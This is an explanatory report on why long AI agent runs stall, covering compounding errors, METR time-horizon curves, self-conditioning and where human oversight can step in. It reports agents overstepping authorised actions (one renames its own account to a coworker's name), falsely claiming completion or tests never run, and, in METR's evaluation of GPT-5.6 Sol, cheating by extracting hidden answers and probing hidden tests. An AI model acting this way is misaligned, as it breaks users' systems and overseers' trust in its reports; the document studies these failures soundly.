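# Why long AI agent runs stall, and what self-correction means for human oversight

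## What a long agent run is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, run programs or send messages. The software shows the model the result of each action and prompts it for the next one. A chatbot usually answers and stops, whereas an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions on one task with nobody directing it. Some of these long runs get stuck in loops, drift away from their goal or end in a result that only looks finished. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, which affects human oversight because much of it relies on a person or a monitoring program catching mistakes partway through.

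By the second half of 2026, agents could work for days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of Claude agents that produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem over 11 days in August 2026. They worked largely autonomously, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable would work on a specification of several pages for up to a dozen hours.

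### A run in a simulated company

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, tested agents in a small imaginary software firm with a code host, shared files, a project tracker and a chat service. A separate language model plays the agent's coworkers, each of whom has a name, a role and responsibilities. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reconstruct one run from the released log. The agent, which used Amazon's 2024 model Nova Pro, had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server.

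The agent had administrator rights in the chat service. In its second browser action it opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people of that name. The agent then guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki and tried two web searches, all without success. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and sent a message that began "Hi Alex" and asked for the repository's address. After that, the agent answered every prompt to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner, 81 times in all, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The account it renamed was its own, according to the log, although Xu and colleagues describe the agent as renaming another user as a shortcut around the hard part of the task.

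We can't tell from one run of an old model how often such things happen, but this run is short and fully recorded, and it helps to separate four things that people tend to call "failure".

A mistake is a step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Wang and colleagues trace the earliest mistake in this run to the agent's decision to alter the user directory rather than search it. An error is the incorrect state that a mistake leaves behind. The renaming left an error in the company's systems, where two accounts now had the same name. The misdirected message left another in the agent's understanding of its work, because it wrongly believed that Alex Turner had received the question. A stall is a stretch in which the agent keeps acting or waiting but gets no nearer its goal. Here the stall took up 81 of the agent's 98 actions. The failed task is the outcome, in this case no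 copy of the repository and no server.

These can occur separately. An agent that mistypes a command, sees it rejected and types it again has made a mistake but left no error. An agent that has done nothing wrong can stall because a colleague really is slow to reply. An agent can also reach its goal and leave errors behind. Wang and colleagues use a definition of a task that allows for this. It has four parts: a goal *G*, conditions *I* that must hold, a set *A* of authorised actions, and a budget *B*. The agent completes the task if *G* is true of the final state. It completes the task within the rules only if every action also belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* hold. If one of the web searches had found the repository, the agent could have started the server and satisfied *G*, even though *A* did not include changes to the user directory.

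### The loop, the harness and the context

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, known as the harness, turns this into action by repeating a cycle. The harness assembles the text that the model will see, which includes instructions, the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action and adds whatever comes back, perhaps a web page or an error message, to the record. One pass through this cycle is a step, and a run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps on one task:

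*x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ

Here *x* is the state of the agent and its surroundings, *a* is an action and *o* is the result the agent observes. The agent sees only part of the state, so its picture of the state can be wrong and stay wrong for many steps. The cycle continues until the model chooses an action that means "finished" or the harness stops the run.

A harness may also confine the agent's commands to a sealed-off computer, retry calls that fail, store notes and divide work among several agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

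A model's context is everything it receives as input when it chooses its next step. The model carries no other record of the run from one call to the next, so it cannot use a fact that has dropped out of the context unless the agent looks it up again. A long run can exceed the context's maximum size, so the harness often replaces earlier context with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary loses detail and can change what a statement means. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified", after which nothing in the context shows that a check is missing.

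Because of such techniques, a long task does not necessarily need a model with a large context. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information from one step or session remains available in a later one. A harness can run a task of many steps with a small context by summarising heavily. A model with a very large context still has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from earlier ones.

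The Fermat project illustrates how much it can matter how agents handle information. Anthropic reports that in several early attempts, the agents had some success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a map of theorem statements and the links between them. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next, so they did not have to reconstruct the project's state from memory. Prove2Me also made proof checking faster and earlier results easier to find, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the map.

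There is no single measure of how long a run is. The Alex Turner run involved many actions and lasted 22 minutes, but it made only two changes outside the agent: the new account name and the message to the wrong person. Repeated failures also add steps, and can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Researchers therefore often describe an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

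### How runs end

A run ends in success when its result meets the goal, and someone or something has to judge whether it does. In The Agent Company, programs usually make this judgement by inspecting the files and services that the agent leaves behind. For one software task they check that the repository is present, that the program exists in built form and that the server is running. Each checkpoint carries points, and Xu and colleagues calculate a score that gives some credit for unfinished work:

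score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *S*

*S* is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A run that earns half the points therefore scores 25%, and only a complete run can score 100%. Checks like these cover only what their designers included. A program that checks whether a server is running will pass a run even if the agent also renamed an account.

The Alex Turner run ended because it used up its budget. A budget may limit steps, time, money or the amount of text the model processes. An agent can also give up, stopping before the task is complete because it cannot see a way to finish. Xu and colleagues noticed informally that OpenAI's GPT-4o was better at giving up early on tasks clearly beyond it than Meta's Llama 3.1, which took more steps, cost nearly twice as much to run and still completed fewer tasks. Giving up may be right, and Wang and colleagues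 treat it as a safe ending when the task's rules allow the agent to abstain or pass the problem to someone else.

A run can also end with a false claim of completion. In another run at the simulated company, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as done without contacting Chen.

Runs also crash. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent, and the work stopped. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

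An agent that invents a final answer or falsely claims to have finished can fail silently, meaning that its last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. The failure is easier to see when an agent uses up its budget while repeating that it is waiting. Of 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied in detail, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer to the task. A language model did the detailed reading, without a systematic human check. The runs came from question-answering and programming tests in closed environments, so the proportions may well differ in ordinary workplaces.

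### Checking, correcting and rescuing

Self-verification is when an agent checks its own work. An agent may report a check that it never carried out. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent, a system that divides work between a planner and several helpers, worked on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The helper responsible for testing ran a script that opened a window, which someone would have had to operate by hand to see whether the bug was gone. The helper reported that the problem "has been resolved" and ended with a note that the output was just an example. The planner then stated that the solution "has been tested" and closed the task, although the log contains no record of a completed interactive test.

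Self-correction means that an agent finds and fixes its own mistake without help from a person or monitor. The agent may still use external feedback, which is a signal from outside the model. For example, an agent that reads the message from a failing test and fixes its code has corrected itself.

To correct a mistake fully, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, locate the step that caused it, and repair what that step left behind. In the Alex Turner run, the agent could have detected the mistake from the screen, where the directory showed the duplicate name and the conversation header showed the wrong recipient. An agent that detected only the long silence might have sent Mike Chen a reminder. To locate the cause, it would have had to connect the silence to the recipient of its message. It would then have had to repair the damage by writing to the real Alex Turner and restoring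 its own account's name. Resetting the agent to an earlier point in the run would not have restored that name, because the change was in the company's systems.

An agent can notice that it is stuck in a loop and still fail to fix the cause. Magentic-One's directing agent keeps a progress log, and in some runs it correctly recorded that the work was in a loop. It then made a new plan, which typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form.

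Studies of self-correction define success differently. Some measure local recovery, which is the removal of one particular error, whether or not the agent later completes the task. Others measure run rescue, which is completion of the task despite an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues compared their own account of where 88 failed runs went wrong with human annotators' labels for the same runs. In 11 runs, they placed the origin of the failure later than the annotators did. In most of these, the agent had achieved local recovery without run rescue, because it repaired the error the annotators marked but then failed because of a different one. An agent can also rescue a run without removing the error, for example by starting the server but leaving the account renamed. A rate of local recovery therefore can't be used as a rate of run rescue.

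### Where people can step in

People can check an agent's work at several points:

- before the run, by approving the agent's plan;
- before each action, by approving or refusing it;
- while the run is in progress, by watching it live and stopping or redirecting the agent if necessary;
- at checkpoints, where the run pauses for review;
- after the run, by reviewing the result.

A program can also do some of this work. A monitor is a person or program that watches a run in progress and can raise an alarm or stop it. An intervention is anything an overseer does during a run to stop, redirect or help the agent.

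Checks made at different times can catch different problems. In the Alex Turner run, a plan to ask the colleague, copy the repository and start the server would have looked sound beforehand. Someone who approved each action could have refused the renaming before it took effect, but might have had to read as many as 98 requests. A live observer could have ended the stall after a few identical replies, and a checkpoint after twenty actions would have fallen soon after the waiting began, but the agent had already renamed the account by then. A person who looked only at the result would have found no server, but might not have inspected the user directory. Wang and colleagues suggest three automatic controls for this case: a rule against changes to the directory, a check that each message goes to the intended person, and an alert to a person after a fixed number of identical waiting turns.

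Interventions remain common in practice. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Melissa Pan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours had required at least one human intervention (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't separate interventions that corrected a mistake from those that only supplied information or changed the request.

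## The case that small errors add up

One explanation for why long runs fail is that small errors add up. Each step carries a small chance of a mistake, so an agent with no special weakness, which looks almost perfect on any one step, can still fail most tasks that take many steps. This explanation can be written as a formula, which makes it easier to test. Most of the tests have used data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do.

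### The arithmetic

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that this probability never changes, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of success over *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

*n*₅₀ = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | 50% length | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
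|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

When the error rate *e* = 1 − *p* is small, the 50% length is close to 0.69 ÷ *e*, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to notice on a ten-step task, where success rises from 90% to 95%, but it increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 138.

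Self-correction breaks the assumption that every error is fatal. Suppose the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, which happens at a rate of *e*(1 − *r*):

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step and no repair, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 steps. If it repairs 55% of its errors, that length rises to about 154 steps, and at 90% it reaches 693, the same gain as a tenfold cut in the error rate. Each additional percentage point of repair adds more steps when the repair rate is already high. Going from no repair to 50% doubles the length, and so does going from 90% to 95%.

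The formula leaves out the steps that repairs take, and the agent can make errors in those steps too. The effect is fairly small. If each repair takes ten extra steps, an agent with a 1% error rate and 90% repair needs about a tenth more steps overall, and its 50% length falls from 693 steps of useful work to roughly 630. It matters more whether a repair leaves problems that make later steps harder, because the formula assumes it doesn't. The formula's *r* is a rate of local recovery. The rate at which whole runs are rescued can't be used in its place, because that rate also depends on how much of the task remains.

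The assumption that *p* is fixed may also be wrong. If earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, accuracy falls during the run and the formula overestimates the success rate.

A step is also a poor unit of work in practice. A stuck agent takes more steps without getting more work done, as in the Alex Turner run, and two agents may need very different numbers of steps for the same job.

### A half-life for agents

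METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by how long it takes people. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR compared each agent's success on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with the time people took to do them. They found that the 50% time horizon of the best agents had been doubling every seven months.

The philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed their results in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time, so that its success declines in the same way as a radioactive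 substance:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which in this model is also its half-life. The formula has the same form as *p*ⁿ, with minutes of human work in place of steps. An hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces.

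Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Higher reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after they reach it at 50%.

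The evidence for the constant-hazard model was reasonable but informal. Ord drew exponential curves, which have one adjustable number, over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, which have two. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent in the data, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord called the results suggestive and asked for a statistical comparison.

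Ord drew two conclusions about causes: that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. If an agent repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task, its hazard rate is lower but still constant. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten has the same success curve as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

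Human success rates, by contrast, fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also suggested that the slower decline could come from pooling people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the group's success rate would fall more slowly than any single constant hazard predicts.

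### The hazard appears to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up from the exponential in survival analysis:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)^*k*)

*s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and *k* sets how the hazard changes with task length. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard by about a quarter.

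Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the agents as clustering around 0.6, though *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the most capable models as 0.6 to 0.9. Newer models had much longer time horizons but about the same *k*. They improved because their hazard was lower at every length, not because it fell faster.

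In that follow-up, dated 4 February 2026, Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard because *k* was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

The change makes a large practical difference away from the 50% mark. Take an agent with a time horizon of four hours, and compare a constant hazard with Weibull curves that have the agents' and the humans' values of *k*:

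| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% time horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

The 16-hour figure for *k* = 0.6 comes from dividing 16 by 4, raising the result to the power 0.6 to get about 2.3, and raising 0.5 to that power, which gives 20%. A lower *k* means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks.

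The bottom row also shows how little these curves can be trusted at the far end, since nobody sets a task that takes 0.15 seconds. METR's own log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Hamilton, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve, and a version of the standard curve with the same slope for all models did best. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible assumption before seeing the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. This uncertainty is a serious problem because much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of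 them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Does a falling hazard show self-correction?

METR's data can't show that agents correct themselves during a run. An agent that repairs its errors, or learns how a program works as it goes along, should become less likely to fail as the run continues, so a falling hazard can look like evidence of self-correction.

The time in these curves is how long each task takes a skilled person. Each run contributes only a pass or a fail, so the curves don't show when during a run an agent went wrong. The apparent hazard in the third hour comes from comparing three-hour tasks with slightly longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they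 complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may therefore finish an eight-hour task in a short run with no errors to correct.

Differences between tasks can also make the overall hazard fall even when it doesn't fall within any run. Demographers know this effect well from populations in which the frail members die early. The death rate among the rest then falls, even if nobody's own risk has changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this argument to time-horizon curves and concludes that they can't distinguish a change in hazard within a task from differences between tasks. Ord had made the same point about mixtures in the original essay.

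For example, an agent might have a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 16 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% time horizon would be about three hours. A constant hazard with that half-life would predict less than 3% success on 16-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25% of them, nearly all from the half that suit it. A Weibull curve through these two points would have a *k* of about 0.4, close to the human value, even though the agent never became less likely to fail as it worked.

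METR's data contain a more extreme mixture of this sort. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now gives an agent six runs at each task. If each run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, compared with the roughly two-thirds that gave the same result in every GPT-5 run.

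This counts against the simplest version of the claim that small errors add up. If failures came from random slips at a similar rate on every task, a second or third attempt would often succeed. An agent that fails a task every time more likely lacks an ability the task requires or repeats the same mistake. Accumulated slips could explain the third of tasks with mixed results. They could also explain some of the consistent failures if those tasks contain many steps that are hard for this agent, but then the error rate must differ greatly from task to task. The figures describe one model from 2025 in one band of task lengths, so the proportions may differ for newer agents.

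The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of risk. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would give a 30-minute task 15 times as much accumulated risk as a two-minute one. By their estimates, it is much easier for an agent to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

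*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes repeated runs on the same task to identify how the hazard changes within it. This avoids mixing easy and hard tasks together. However, the measured hazard would still combine how often an agent errs with how often it repairs the damage. Separating the two requires finding the errors in the record of each run and tracing what happened to them.

### Where time horizons stand

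Time horizons are still the most widely used measure of how long a task agents can handle, and they have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

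Cotra also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and none was longer than 30 hours. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, few failures show where its limit lies, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve and on a handful of results.

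In METR's research note, leaving out public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this would have been a better performance. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved its halfway point toward longer tasks.

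The human times are uncertain too. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and combines the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR (2026) also re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

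Cheating caused a larger problem. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. The estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

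| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work. The interval was so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A run that ends in cheating does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the horizon, and counting it as a success may overestimate it.

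METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the range of the measure, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

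Time horizons on everyday work seem to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about the work their staff give to agents. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough, because they compare an extrapolation from benchmark scores with company data collected in other ways. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An agent is therefore probably much more likely to fail during an hour of ordinary work than during an hour of METR's self-contained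 tasks, so an error rate estimated from the benchmark can't simply be applied to the workplace.

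## The case that an agent's own history misleads it

At each step, the model reads a record of what it has already done. A second explanation for stalled runs is that this record makes the next step worse. The compounding formula doesn't account for this effect, because it gives every step the same chance of a mistake.

Four mechanisms could have this effect:

- Models use a long input less well than a short one, even if it contains no mistakes.
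- Mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely, which researchers call self-conditioning.
- Compaction removes things the agent still needs, such as what it tried and why that failed.
- Repeated actions in the context encourage the model to repeat them again.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Cutting old steps from the context should help if the problem is length, old mistakes or repetition, but makes things worse if the problem is missing information.

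### A running sum with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of task length and earlier mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the model received one word per turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "drive" stood for 12 and "alone" for −5, the right answers would be 12 and then 7. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

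The models in this first test answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost flawlessly when they did only one of these, but had more trouble keeping a running total.

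A constant error rate would also make long runs fail, so Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy on each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answered 13 and then 8 in the example above would have got the second turn right. With a constant error rate, this accuracy would be the same at turn 100 as at turn 10, but it fell steadily.

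To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history contained no mistakes, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, so the mistakes also contributed.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, did worse as the share of planted mistakes in their history rose, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. A model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text may continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake, and getting better at prediction would not necessarily prevent this.

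Self-conditioning had little effect on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training may have steered them toward correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also have helped that the context no longer included the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked through each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

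This resistance differs from self-correction because a model that makes no new mistakes after an old one still carries the old error in its total. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the total at every turn. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while rechecking.

The same paper measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than about six. These scores are now dated, and they provide little evidence about self-conditioning because a model has no earlier answers to read in a single turn.

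### Failed attempts at the same problem

Later work found that reasoning models resist a whole failed solution in their context less well than a wrong number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect drafts of a solution, told them to check each draft, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B dropped from 65% to 41% on a 2024 set of competition problems. The strongest models lost much less. On a 2025 set, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On each of the other three sets of competition problems, one of these two models lost nothing.

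The new solutions also resembled the failed ones. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced trees closer to the draft's tree than models that started fresh did. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

An agent's context probably resembles this test more than the running sum. An agent that has tried to fix a bug three times has three failed attempts at the same problem in its context, often with the reasoning that led to them. But the drafts in the experiment came from a small group of open models, so most of the tested models were reading other models' mistakes.

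A history of errors can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that once agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. Some of this gap may arise because certain types of error are easier to fix.

It is hard to tell how often self-conditioning ruins real runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% in a text-based household game. They warn that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is often subjective. An agent's related mistakes may also all come from one misunderstanding, rather than the first mistake causing the rest.

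In agent tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of length from other causes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came at the end of a longer history. The information the agents needed was still in the context, but they mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgotten constraints, became the main problems as tasks required more steps. A language model assigned most of the labels, after a check against human experts on 40 runs. Tasks with more steps also produce longer histories, so this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of a longer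 history from the effect of needing more steps.

### What happens when the context is shorter

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. In three of these the model receives a series of instructions: to update account balances, follow a variable through a chain of assignments, or edit a short piece of text. Mittal presented the same instructions in three ways and measured how fast success declined from two steps to 32:

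| Regime | What the model saw | Change in the odds of success when the steps double |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −36% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-forward state | −50% |
| Padded | All the instructions in one turn | −33% |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The percentages follow from Mittal's fitted slopes of −0.44 (natural), −0.69 (compressed) and −0.40 (padded). An agent that succeeded on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks at the natural rate, but only 36% at the compressed rate. The difference between the natural and padded rates was not statistically significant.

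Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, rather than the length of the context. The padded result supports this and also counts against self-conditioning as the main cause in these tasks. A model that receives everything in one turn has no earlier answers to imitate, yet its success fell about as fast, from a lower starting point. The compressed result is harder to interpret because compression also removed information, and that loss could have hidden a benefit from the shorter context.

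Sinha and colleagues found the reverse on the running-sum task, where Gemma 3 did better the fewer recent turns it could see. The model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word for that task, so old turns contain nothing useful. Mittal's tasks, however, sometimes depend on several balances or an assignment made many turns earlier. Whether a shorter context helps therefore seems to depend on what was removed.

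Accuracy also fell within Mittal's long runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last, which fits the idea that an agent's history makes its later steps worse. Agents rarely recovered once they had made a mistake.

The study has serious limits. All its tasks are synthetic, and the comparison of contexts left out the one task in which agents choose their own tool calls. The models were old or small by September 2026, and the proprietary ones were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

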